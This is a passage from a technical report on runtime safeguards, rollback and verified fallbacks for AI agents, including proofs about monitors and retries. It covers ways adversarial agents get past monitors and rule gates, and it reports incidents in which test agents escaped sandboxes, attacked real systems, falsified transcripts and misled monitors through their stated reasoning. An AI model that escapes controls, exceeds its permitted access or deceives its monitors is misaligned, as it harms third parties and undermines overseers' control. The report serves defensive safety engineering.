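POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before the action runs. Experts first write down how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, the program searches for a sequence of actions that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, and a compensating action loses points for whatever it cannot restore, such as a fee. An irreversible step or an effect on an outside party scores 0. The plan gets the score of its worst step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, it refuses a booking whose cancellation would score 0.7, even if every other step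 is fully reversible.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on customer-service tasks in three fields, with 150 runs for each combination of model and field. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points out of 1, but the best model fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On retail tasks, one model fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the gains may come from stopping weak agents from making changes. POLAR also does not establish that its undo plan would work, because it checks the plan against the present state and does not simulate the state after the action, when the plan would be needed.

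### Whether capable agents recover well

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured recovery separately from ordinary ability. They ran each task twice under otherwise the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, and counted how often an agent that succeeded in the normal run also succeeded in the faulty one. The main fault was a lost acknowledgement, in which the service carries out a request but the reply never arrives.

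Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of normal runs but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Newer commercial models were no better. When the software simply repeated failed calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of normal runs and recovered in 21% of the cases it could otherwise handle, while GLM-5.2 completed 77% and recovered in 22%. Repeating the calls produced duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 66% of Gemini's runs.

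How well a method worked depended on when the fault struck. These are the recovery rates of the two commercial models on four tasks that consist of several changes:

| Response to the error | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then repeat if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

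Repeating an interrupted call is harmless if the call had not yet changed anything. If it was interrupted partway through its changes, repeating it nearly always fails, because the call was not written to start from a partly changed state. Checking before repeating the call helped with only one of the four tasks. In another task, which changed the structure of a database, the interrupted call had created some of the tables without recording them in the catalogue, and no method recovered from that.

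Most of the difference comes from the software around the agent. Only three of the twelve test services recognised idempotency keys. Adding that ability to the other nine raised the commercial models' recovery rate after a lost acknowledgement from 33% to 97%. A company may gain more from fixing its services than from buying a better model.

### Recovering the database migration

The right recovery for the migration depends on which database holds the complete records. While the lock is on, nobody can write, so the old database stays complete whatever the agent has done to the copy. Once the lock is off and the service uses the new database, customers' orders go only there.

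| Interrupted step | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 1. Lock writing | Release the lock. |
| 2. Copy records | Release the lock, stop the copying job and discard the copy. |
| 3. Check the copy | Release the lock and discard the copy, even if the check succeeded. |
| 4. Redirect the service | Point every server back to the old database, then release the lock. |
| 5. Unlock and delete | Make sure the lock is off, stay with the new database and put off the deletion. |

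In step 1, the lock may not have taken effect, but releasing a lock that is not set does no harm. In steps 2 and 3, the copy goes out of date with the first new order, so a later attempt has to copy again. Step 4 needs the most care because if the lock is released while some servers use the old database and others the new one, orders will end up in both, and somebody will have to merge them by hand. Going back to the old database is better than finishing the redirection because it does not depend on the agent's copy being correct.

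After the lock comes off in step 5, going back to the old database would lose every order placed since, just as dropping the table in Waghmare and Sufi's test erased the later row. If the copy then turns out to be faulty, the company has to keep the new orders and fill in the missing records from the old database. The agent should therefore be unable to delete the old database until a person has confirmed that the new one works. If the agent has already deleted it before the lock comes off, the service has to stay on the new database, and a backup made while the lock was on is the only source for missing records.

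None of this should be the agent's job once the company has stopped trusting it. AgentRewind lets the agent choose the checkpoint and write the note to its successor, which is reasonable for an honest mistake. An agent that works against the company could decline to rewind, and a planted instruction could pass through the note into the next attempt. The handover should instead go like this:

1. The operator's software revokes the agent's credentials at the database and stops its jobs. Revoking them only in the agent's own records is not enough, because a restored checkpoint could bring them back.
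2. A small program with its own credentials reads the state of the lock and the service directly, without relying on the agent's account.
3. If the lock has held without a break since before the copying began, the program points the service to the old database and releases the lock. If the lock is already off, it leaves the service where it is.
4. A person, with the log of tool calls, decides what to do with the copy and the old database.

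Only the program's part is urgent. The person can take a day to do the rest, and can also decide whether this agent or another may try again.

### When a rollback counts as a verified fallback

A verified fallback acts before the system violates a safety property, while most of the methods above act afterwards. If the rule is that no customer record may ever be missing, restoring a deleted record from a backup comes too late. Restoring it can still satisfy a rule that no record may be missing for more than an hour, which is also a safety property and, for many companies, the one that matters. Relaxing the rule in this way does not help with a leaked password, because the leak cannot be undone.

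Like any fallback in a simplex design, a rollback routine counts as verified only if it has a proven recoverable region and a decision module that switches to it in time. The proof must cover both the states the routine passes through and the one it restores. The routine must also work without the agent's cooperation, and every outside service it needs must respond within a known time.

The program for the migration can meet these conditions. Its recoverable region includes the states in which the old database is intact and the lock is at most seven minutes old, even if the service has already moved. If the service still uses the old database, the lock can be up to nine minutes old.

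Cordon comes close for effects it can hold back, because nothing in the real system needs repair before the commit. Cordon tests its method of discarding changes but does not prove it correct. POLAR does not prove that its undo plans work, and SagaLLM's cancellations depend on hotels and airlines that have not promised any response times.

A proof about a routine that restores checkpoints must also cover the software that saves and reloads them. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) provides a machine-checked contract for how such software must behave when a workflow is saved, interrupted and resumed. Rules that block or approve an agent's actions also depend on this behaviour, because an approval that reappears after a checkpoint is restored could let an action through a second time.

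## What holds against every possible policy

The recovery program for the migration works as well against a hostile agent as against a clumsy one, because it has its own credentials and reads the lock directly. A safeguard that acts before the harm can be equally strong, but its guarantee then has to take this form:

P(violation under π) ≤ δ for every policy π.

A guarantee that holds against every possible policy must hold even against an adversary who has read the safeguard's code and knows exactly what it will refuse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, treat the agent itself as this adversary. They assume that it knows the rules and the checking procedure, can deceive anyone who reads its messages, and can split a forbidden plan into harmless-looking steps. They also assume that it can act only through the monitor and cannot change the rules or the program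 that checks them. In one of their tests, an agent tried for twelve rounds to get data out of a simulated company, then gave up and acknowledged that it could not be done.

### Error rates measured on a sample

A measured error rate is only an average over a test, so it is a weaker claim than one that holds against every possible policy. It can also be far too low for defects unlike those tested. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote programs that decide whether an agent's finished work is acceptable, and tested them on work with deliberate defects. After repairs, the programs accepted none of 209 defective pieces, which would put the error rate below 1.8% with 95% confidence. The same programs, unchanged, then accepted 14 of 60 pieces (23.3%) with new kinds of defects, such as a data-processing agreement with all its headings but no text under them.

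Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap in monitors that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. One such monitor ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but it caught none of the 38 cases containing an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate. Two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao notes that even a correctly calibrated threshold does not cover all policies at once.

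### Checking candidates one at a time

Suppose a safeguard tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5% of the time. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* works out what happens if the agent may try again after a refusal. An agent that submits one unsafe action after another, each tested on a separate noisy measurement, gets at least one through in *k* tries with probability

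1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

That is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. If the errors are not independent, the probability after 10 tries can be anywhere from 5%, if all the tests fail together, to 50%, if no two ever fail together.

Retries do much less damage if the agent usually proposes something good. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that an agent that retries until the checker accepts ends up with a wrong action with probability *b*/*s*. Here *b* is the chance, on each attempt, that the agent proposes something wrong and the checker accepts it, and *s* is the chance that the checker accepts the proposal, right or wrong. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong proposals and 95% of right ones, then *b* is 0.5%, *s* is 86%, and the result is wrong in about 0.6% of cases. With the same checker, an adversary that proposes only wrong actions makes *b* equal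 to *s*, so the result is certain to be wrong.

This formula assumes that attempts are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that real agents do better against a checker than the formula predicts, because each refusal gives them information about what the checker accepts.

### Judging the whole set of admitted actions

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance* addresses this problem by judging every action the safeguard would admit, before the agent picks one. An action is safe in a given state if it keeps the safety property and leaves the fallback able to keep it afterwards. At each step *t*, the safeguard uses what it has observed to compute an admitted set *A*ₜ. The agent's proposed action runs if it is in *A*ₜ; otherwise the fallback takes over. The safeguard is *setwise sound* at level αₜ if the probability that *A*ₜ contains any unsafe action is at most αₜ, whatever the agent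 has done so far.

The paper's separation theorem has two parts. In a single step, the highest probability with which any agent can get an unsafe proposal executed is exactly the probability that *A*ₜ contains one. Over a run of *T* steps,

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α<sub>T</sub> + η.

The last term, η, is the residual risk of the *design-time certificate*. The certificate is the engineers' argument, made before deployment, that the system stays safe if only safe proposals run and the fallback takes over whenever a proposal is refused.

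The first part holds because an unsafe proposal can run only if it is in *A*ₜ. Whatever the agent does, the probability that an unsafe proposal runs is therefore at most the probability that *A*ₜ contains one. The theorem allows for an agent that knows the true state, the contents of *A*ₜ and every chance event up to that moment. Such an agent reaches this limit by picking an unsafe member of the set whenever there is one.

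A violation can occur during a run only if the admitted set contained an unsafe action at some step or the certificate was wrong. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the per-step levels plus η, the probability that the certificate is wrong. With a level of one in a million per step, 1,000 steps and an η of 0.1%, this bound is 0.2%. With a level of 5% per step, the bound reaches 100% within 20 steps and no longer provides any guarantee.

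Setwise soundness is necessary for the single-step result because, for any flaw in the set, some agent exploits it. A system can still be safe without setwise soundness. An action outside the safe set may be harmless, and only lacks a proof that the fallback could recover from it.

Replacing the agent during a run leaves the bound unchanged. "Follow one model for 500 steps, then another" is itself a policy, so the theorem covers it. The levels αₜ hold after every possible history, including one that a different agent created. The safety argument therefore still holds if a company upgrades the model or an attacker takes it over. A worse agent proposes more actions that the safeguard refuses, so it gets less done.

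### One estimate of the state for all candidates

The safeguard can compute such a set by estimating the state once instead of running a separate statistical test on each candidate. It then allows only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the estimate.

Suppose a car's distance sensor stays accurate to within 3 metres throughout 999 drives in 1,000. The decision module subtracts 3 metres from each reading and applies its usual rule, which at 20 m/s requires 54.35 metres. It leaves the agent in control at a reading of 60, which counts as 57, but switches to the fallback at a reading of 56, which counts as 53. While the sensor is accurate to within 3 metres, every action the module admits is safe. Sensor error therefore adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of the whole drive, however many actions the agent proposes.

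The margin has to hold for all measurements at once. If the state consists of 13 quantities, each with a 95% chance of being within its margin, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 are within their margins is only 51%. How much the safeguard can admit also depends on how much of the state it can observe.

### What the theorem assumes

| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
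| Every action passes through the safeguard (the no-bypass condition). | An agent that gets around the safeguard with probability *p* can run an unsafe action with at least that probability, however good the admitted set is. |
| The admitted set does not depend on unverified claims by the agent. | If the safeguard waives a check when the agent reports high confidence, an adversary will always report high confidence. |
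| The levels αₜ apply to the whole set and hold after every possible history. | An error rate for single candidates grows with retries, and one calibrated on a particular agent's runs may not hold for another agent. |
| The design-time certificate fails with probability at most η, whichever agent is in use. | The fallback can fail even though every admitted action passed its check, for instance because the lock takes longer to release than the engineers assumed. |

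The safeguard may use the agent's suggestions if they can only shrink the admitted set. The sets must also meet a technical mathematical condition, which holds automatically if the possible actions can be numbered one by one. Tool calls can be numbered this way because each is a finite string of text.

The theorem covers one safeguard on one path to action. A language-model agent may have several paths, such as a shell, an email account and a browser. If each had its own safeguard, engineers would have to derive a new bound.

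### A learned monitor that allows retries

The admitted set of a learned monitor consists of every call that it would pass. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions, but the probability that its admitted set contains a dangerous action is much higher than 17%, and is close to 100% wherever the agent could make one of the calls that the classifier misses. The bound is then too weak to be useful, and lowering the average miss rate does not help much while the classifier still misses any dangerous calls. Training cannot always eliminate these misses. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no efficient outside filter can distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones.

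A company could halt the agent at the first refusal. This removes the retries, so an adversary that has to guess succeeds 5% of the time instead of 92%. Halting doesn't stop an adversary that already knows of a dangerous call the monitor will pass, because it makes that call first and never triggers a refusal. If the company restarts the agent after every halt, a guessing adversary still gets fifty tries over fifty runs. Gao adds that a monitor that halts at its first alarm needs its own evaluation, because error rates measured over a full set of attempts include attempts the halt would have prevented.

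The same arithmetic applies to people who approve actions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests at first but misses more when tired, with no other monitor in place. A compromised agent that kept asking got a severe action approved in every run. When the reviewer never tired, it still succeeded in 92.6% of runs. The paper proposes an *approval budget*, after which the system denies all requests. With a budget of three requests and a 10% miss rate for each, the chance of a wrong approval is at most 30%.

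Adding judges can lower the average error, but that average is still not a bound that holds for every policy. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), He and Yu had a panel of language models vote on proposed changes to cloud systems. Unsafe approvals fell to 0.3%, from 18.5% when the proposing agent checked its own changes. In a stress test where the panel's members always failed together, the rate was 8.4%. He and Yu prove that no change takes effect without the required signed votes, but they can only estimate how often the votes are right.

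### A deterministic rule gate

A deterministic rule gate gives the same answer to the same call in the same state, so repeating a refused call achieves nothing. If its rules are correct and its information about the state is accurate, the gate admits no unsafe action. The remaining risks are a wrong estimate of the state and an invalid certificate. The rules are also outside the text that the model reads, so an attacker cannot override them by manipulating that text, as *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out.

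An adversary that finds a gap in the rules, though, gets through every time instead of one time in twenty. Aljumaily and colleagues tested four gates on 33 calls that would each have had a forbidden effect. Some used tricks such as adding an outsider to a list of permitted recipients.

| Gate | Forbidden calls admitted |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 |
| Simple checks on the contents of calls | 18 of 33 |
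| More careful checks | 6 of 33 |
| Only what the user's task requires | 1 of 33 |

They also ran two small language models against a fixed set of attacks. The larger, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed the attacker's call in 84% of attack episodes, and the strictest gate let an attack through in 7.7%.

Translating a policy from ordinary language into rules, as MENTOR does, can also leave gaps. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), existing systems typically use a language model for this translation and do not validate the result.

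### Simplex

In the classic Simplex design, the decision module knows the exact state and applies a fixed test, so every αₜ is zero. The bound then reduces to η, which agrees with the proof by induction. The theorem covers shields in the same way.

This protection also holds against malware. The Stuxnet worm reprogrammed industrial controllers and, in one case, drove a motor up to 1,410 hertz and then down to 2, when its normal range was 807 to 1,210. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) responded in *S3A* with a version of Simplex that keeps a physical system safe even if an attacker fully controls the main computer. They put the fallback and the decision module on a separate chip that the main computer cannot alter, and they assume only authorised engineers can access it.

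### What an adversary can still do

The bound covers only the stated safety property. An adversary can still disrupt the system without violating that property by proposing only inadmissible actions. The fallback then acts at every step, so the car stays parked and the migration never finishes. This is a *denial of service*, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its users.

An outsider can also cause this by planting text that leads the agent to propose forbidden actions or sets off a monitor's alarm. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes attacks that exploit a robot's safety triggers to freeze it or make it stop repeatedly. According to the survey, a robot that is out of action at a critical time can be as serious a problem as one that does something dangerous.

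No safeguard can force an agent to do useful work, but a company can replace an agent that keeps triggering the fallback, and under the theorem the replacement needs no new safety argument. Engineers can also build a fallback that does the essential part of the job. For example, the Boeing 777's secondary controller can still fly the aircraft, whereas a fallback that only brakes a car leaves its passengers stranded. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations of such safeguards report task success and recovery as well as false alarms, since frequent unnecessary stops do not resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

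An adversary can also waste time, money and attention, because the safeguard has to check every proposal and every request for approval takes up somebody's time. A limit on the use of these resources is a safety property, so a safeguard can enforce one, but writing the limit down is not enough. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' own software, a task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for over 300 because the program checked the time only between attempts.

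Harm that the specification does not name is harder to prevent. An agent could lock writing for eight minutes, release it for a second and lock it again, all day. It would never break the ten-minute rule or trigger the fallback, yet customers could hardly place an order. Limiting the total locked time to twenty minutes a day would stop this, and that limit is also a safety property, but it would not stop the agent from sending the customer records to a competitor.

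*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into rule gates, shows the problem in a test with a banking agent. The gate blocked the payment in all 240 cases where the agent tried to pay the attacker's account. But in 2.8% of the banking cases, the agent diverted a payment to someone already in the account's history, and the gate allowed it.

In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, a compromised agent behind the strictest gate never carried out a severe action, but in 23.1% of runs it did harm through permitted actions, such as writing a false report. They scored the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10 because they rated every file write as 3, whatever the file contained. A false report about a pressure valve could be far worse than that. When simulated reviewers also checked permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted text, the share of runs with harm fell to 8.7%.

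## Where the guarantees break: bypass, hidden state and wrong models

The separation theorem holds against an adversary that can do anything except bypass the safeguard. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did bypass their safeguards.

### Agents that left their test environments

To measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to see their full capability. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for a way to cheat on their tests.

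The sandboxes were also supposed to keep the agents apart. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had shared an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Agents that fail repeatedly keep trying other approaches, and each attempt is another chance to find a gap in the safeguard.

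After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents it found. It later found a fourth, and its longer assessment in September covers all four. Each happened during an exercise in which a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

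In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice machine unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a second misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in between it broke into someone else's machine.

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident with Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, but the project's developer rejected it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to its tests.

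| Incident | What failed | Would a verified fallback have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | The no-bypass condition. The package service was a second way out. | Only if an early alarm had triggered it. |
| Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and a research model at Anthropic | The engineers' picture of the environment. They thought there was no way out, so they did not guard it. | Probably not. Nothing would have triggered it, and it could not have repaired other people's systems. |
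| Early Opus 4.6 at Anthropic | The same, and the command to stop. | Yes. A tested way to end the run would probably have been enough. |
| Mythos 5 at the UK institute | The path was open, and nothing on it stopped the harmful actions. | Not much. A check before each submission would have done more. |

OpenAI's agents used a route that no decision module controlled. They were also damaging another company's systems, where a fallback run by OpenAI would have had no authority to act.

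Stopping the tests, on the other hand, would have been safe, because no customer waits for a cybersecurity test to finish. Halting is a good fallback there as long as it happens before the agents have set anything running elsewhere. OpenAI had an opportunity to halt on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity from the same kind of test. Staff traced it to the agents' use of the package service, but advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 5 they discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws they had found.

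Testing resumed on July 7, and the events that led to the attack began the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, six days after the attack had ended. It is now developing a tool to halt all tests of a given kind at once, but someone will still have to decide to use it. A rule that automatically suspended a run after an alert would not require that decision, but it would also interrupt some harmless runs, which matters little in testing but much more in a live service.

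Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught its first three incidents. The classifier from Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. New monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox reliably caught all of this behaviour. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this is weak evidence about how they would handle a new kind of escape.

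### When the safeguard cannot see the state

Even a safeguard on the only path to action can fail if two different situations look alike to it. Suppose the migration agent has copied 100,000 records and asks to delete the old database. In the good state, the copy is perfect. In the bad state, 100 of the copied records are corrupted. The safeguard has time to check only 105 records, which it picks at random. In the good state they are always clean. In the bad state, the chance of finding at least one corrupted record is

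1 − 0.999¹⁰⁵ ≈ 10%,

and the rest of the time the safeguard sees exactly what it would see in the good state.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* proves a limit on how well any safeguard can do in this position. It involves three quantities:

- α is the risk, in the bad state, that the safeguard admits an unsafe action.
- β is the usefulness lost, which is the probability that the safeguard refuses the deletion in the good state, where it would be safe.
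- δ is how well the evidence distinguishes the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Formally, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event the safeguard could observe.

The limit is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the example, δ is 0.1. If the company wants the safeguard to permit the deletion in 95% of good cases, β is 0.05, so α is at least 0.85. This means the safeguard will let the agent delete the old database at least 85% of the time when the copy is corrupted.

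The proof relies on the safeguard's decision depending only on the evidence. In the good state, the safeguard permits the deletion 95% of the time. Switching to the bad state changes the probability of any decision by at most 10 percentage points, so the safeguard still permits the deletion at least 85% of the time.

This limit applies to halting monitors, simplex decision modules and shields. A more intelligent monitor cannot overcome it, because the evidence lacks the necessary information, but better evidence can help. Checking 3,000 records instead of 105 raises δ to about 0.95, and comparing every record raises it to 1, although this takes time while the lock is on.

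Repeating a noisy measurement helps distinguish two states, but only slowly. For a sensor with Gaussian noise, δ after *T* readings is at most √*T*/2 times the gap between the states, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the gap is a tenth of a standard deviation, δ is at most 0.05 after one reading and at most 0.5 after a hundred. If the sensor doesn't respond to the difference, no number of readings will reveal it.

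The limit does not make safe operation impossible. The paper gives three ways to live with the ambiguity, and all of them are available in the migration:

1. Rule out the bad state in advance. The company could use a copying program that engineers have proved to copy every record correctly or else report failure.
2. Allow only actions that are safe in both states. The agent could take the old database offline but not delete it.
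3. Hand over to a fallback that is safe in both states. It could point the service back to the old database and release the lock.

A halting monitor can use the third way only if stopping is safe in both states. Here it is not, because the lock would stay on.

Crenshaw used the third approach in a laboratory where software tracked model cars with a camera. The position estimates were unreliable, and cars sometimes collided. In the redesigned system, the software reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported a confidence level, so that other components could stop any car whose position was uncertain. This fallback works for model cars but not for aircraft, which have to keep flying even when their position is uncertain.

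### When the agent influences the evidence

The agent itself can make two states harder to tell apart. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, so those transcripts did not accurately show what had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. An agent that fully controlled a safeguard's inputs could reduce δ to zero.

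An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran a monitor on the transcript, and it flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The results Mythos 5 saw during the incident contained evidence that the systems were real. When separate copies of the model saw the same results one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

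Removing the model's reasoning from the monitor's input does not always help. The monitor would have caught the research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. When given only the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because they did not show whether anybody had been harmed. Better design can fix the failure in Mythos 5's case, where unverified claims influenced the decision, but the research model's case looks more like a true hidden state, which requires better evidence.

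Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements.

Models also assess whether their surroundings are real. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it had treated the situation as fake in some way. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, error rates measured in tests may not apply in real use. This does not affect a guarantee that holds for every policy.

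### When the environment changes

A recoverable region is calculated from a model of the environment, so it can become wrong when the environment changes. In the earlier example, which assumed a dry road, the fallback took over when the car was 49.75 metres from the wall and travelling at 21 m/s, and braking at 5 m/s² stopped it in time. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 73.5 metres to stop. Even though the module follows its rule exactly, the car hits the wall at about 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

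Software environments change in the same way, often without notice. Suppose a database update makes releasing the lock take up to four minutes instead of one. A fallback that waits until the ninth minute can then finish as late as the thirteenth. A halting monitor has the same weakness if it relies on the database to release the lock automatically, because an update could turn that feature off. A shield is at least as exposed, since it lets the agent go up to the limit of what the model classifies as recoverable.

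Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, extended simplex to physical failures that change how a system responds to its controls. They describe the system by the equation

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *f*(*x*, *t*),

where *x* is the state and *u* is the control input. The matrices *A* and *B* are known and describe normal behaviour. The function *f* is unknown and covers everything else, including damage. Engineers need to know only limits on how large *f* can be and how fast it can vary with the state, both in normal operation and after a failure.

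A verified component, the *uncertainty monitor*, compares how the system actually moves with how *A* and *B* predict it should move. It filters out rapid fluctuations, and what remains is an estimate of *f*. Wang and colleagues prove that this estimate exactly equals the filtered value of *f*, whatever the agent does, so a faulty agent cannot spoil it. The fallback takes over in either of two cases:

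- The estimate is larger than *f* could make it in normal operation, which means that the environment has changed.
- The state is about to leave the safe region, as in ordinary simplex.

The fallback also has to work in the damaged system. It uses an estimate of *f* to cancel part of the disturbance, and a proof shows that the real system then stays within a distance ε of the path an ideal, undamaged system would follow. The designers therefore start with a region that the ideal system would never leave and move its boundary inwards by at least ε. If the fallback takes over inside this smaller region, the real system will stay inside the original one, even if it drifts from the ideal path by up to ε.

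In 5,000 simulated aircraft runs, each with a physical failure and with varied starting states and failure times, the uncertainty monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds 99.9% of the time. It missed a disturbance that vibrated too fast for its filter, though the ordinary switching rule would still have caught the result later. The monitor also does not react to bad commands from the agent, because they do not change how the aircraft responds. In another run, the agent began issuing random commands after 0.25 seconds, and the ordinary rule switched to the fallback at 0.56 seconds. The fallback then kept the aircraft within its limits through two physical failures.

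Allowing for failures shrinks the region, so the fallback takes over sooner. Allowing for worse failures increases ε, and if ε is too large, no region is left. Engineers can reduce ε by making the fallback react more strongly, but this can make it less robust. They can also prepare several fallbacks, each with its own region, and use whichever covers the current state. The proof assumes that sensors and actuators keep working and that failures do not follow one another too quickly. It also assumes that the safety limits stay the same, although a badly damaged aircraft may need tighter ones.

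Some of this applies to software. A trusted program could set and release a lock on an empty test table before the migration and at intervals during it, and measure how long each release takes. If a release took longer than expected, the fallback could start earlier. The company could also plan for a four-minute release from the beginning. The fallback would then have to start by minute six, so an agent whose copying job takes up to six minutes would have to start copying as soon as the lock was set.

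Software lacks a limit on *f*. Engineers can estimate how much damage to a wing changes an aircraft's motion, but an update to an online service can completely change the meaning of a command, and measuring release times would not reveal the change. A company can avoid some of these changes by freezing software versions during a task, but it usually cannot freeze services that other companies run.

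### The rule that nobody wrote

Even a safeguard with complete observations and a perfect model of its environment can allow serious harm if its rules leave something out. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded that company's user records and deleted an account. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the exercise machine could reach it. The instructions did not state which systems were in bounds.

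Anthropic replayed moments from this run with small additions and recorded how often the model's next step involved the real company. In some of those cases, the model only read the company's pages.

| Addition | Replays in which the model engaged with the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

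Supplying the missing rule made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made little. Mythos 5 also behaved much the same when Anthropic replayed its incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A verified fallback would have had the same gap. Even if engineers had proved that it prevents lasting damage to any machine in the exercise, Opus 4.7 could have read and deleted a stranger's data without triggering it. The proof would still have been correct, but it would not have covered the stranger's machine, which was outside the exercise.

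Engineers can reduce this danger by listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. A gate that allows connections only to the exercise's own machines doesn't need a rule about companies with similar names. If the list omits a useful action, somebody usually notices and complains, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until it causes harm. But an agent can still get out through a system on the list, as OpenAI's agents did through a service they were supposed to use.

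### Isolating the trusted part

Control engineers have worked for years on what to do when an attacker takes over the main controller. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a drone whose computer runs two separate environments, a normal one with the ordinary flight software and a secure one with only the few components needed to control the drone. The secure environment keeps the drone flying if an attack shuts down the flight controller, and brings the drone home if it detects a suspicious change to the flight plan.

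Mohan and colleagues separated the two with a second chip in S3A. The drone instead uses virtualization, which lets one processor run several systems as if each had its own computer. This saves hardware, but the virtualization software becomes part of the trusted computing base, because an attacker who defeats it can reach both environments. The secure environment also constantly uses processing power, and engineers must build and check a second controller. The university gives no figures for either.

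This idea carries over to software agents better than any other that control engineers have developed against attackers. A company can run the agent in one virtual machine and keep the gate, the credentials and the recovery program on another computer. The OpenAI incident shows how much this setup depends on the separation between them. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. Network controls outside that machine still blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got through only by using the package service. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network control around high-risk tests and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that they share.

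### Restarting before the damage is done

*Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes another approach, which limits how long an attacker who has taken over the whole computer can keep control of it. A hardware timer that the main software cannot change repeatedly restarts the computer, and each restart loads a clean copy of the software from protected storage. For a short period after each restart, the computer accepts no outside connections and runs only trusted code. This code steers the system to a safer state if necessary, calculates how long it can safely give up control, and sets the timer for the next restart.

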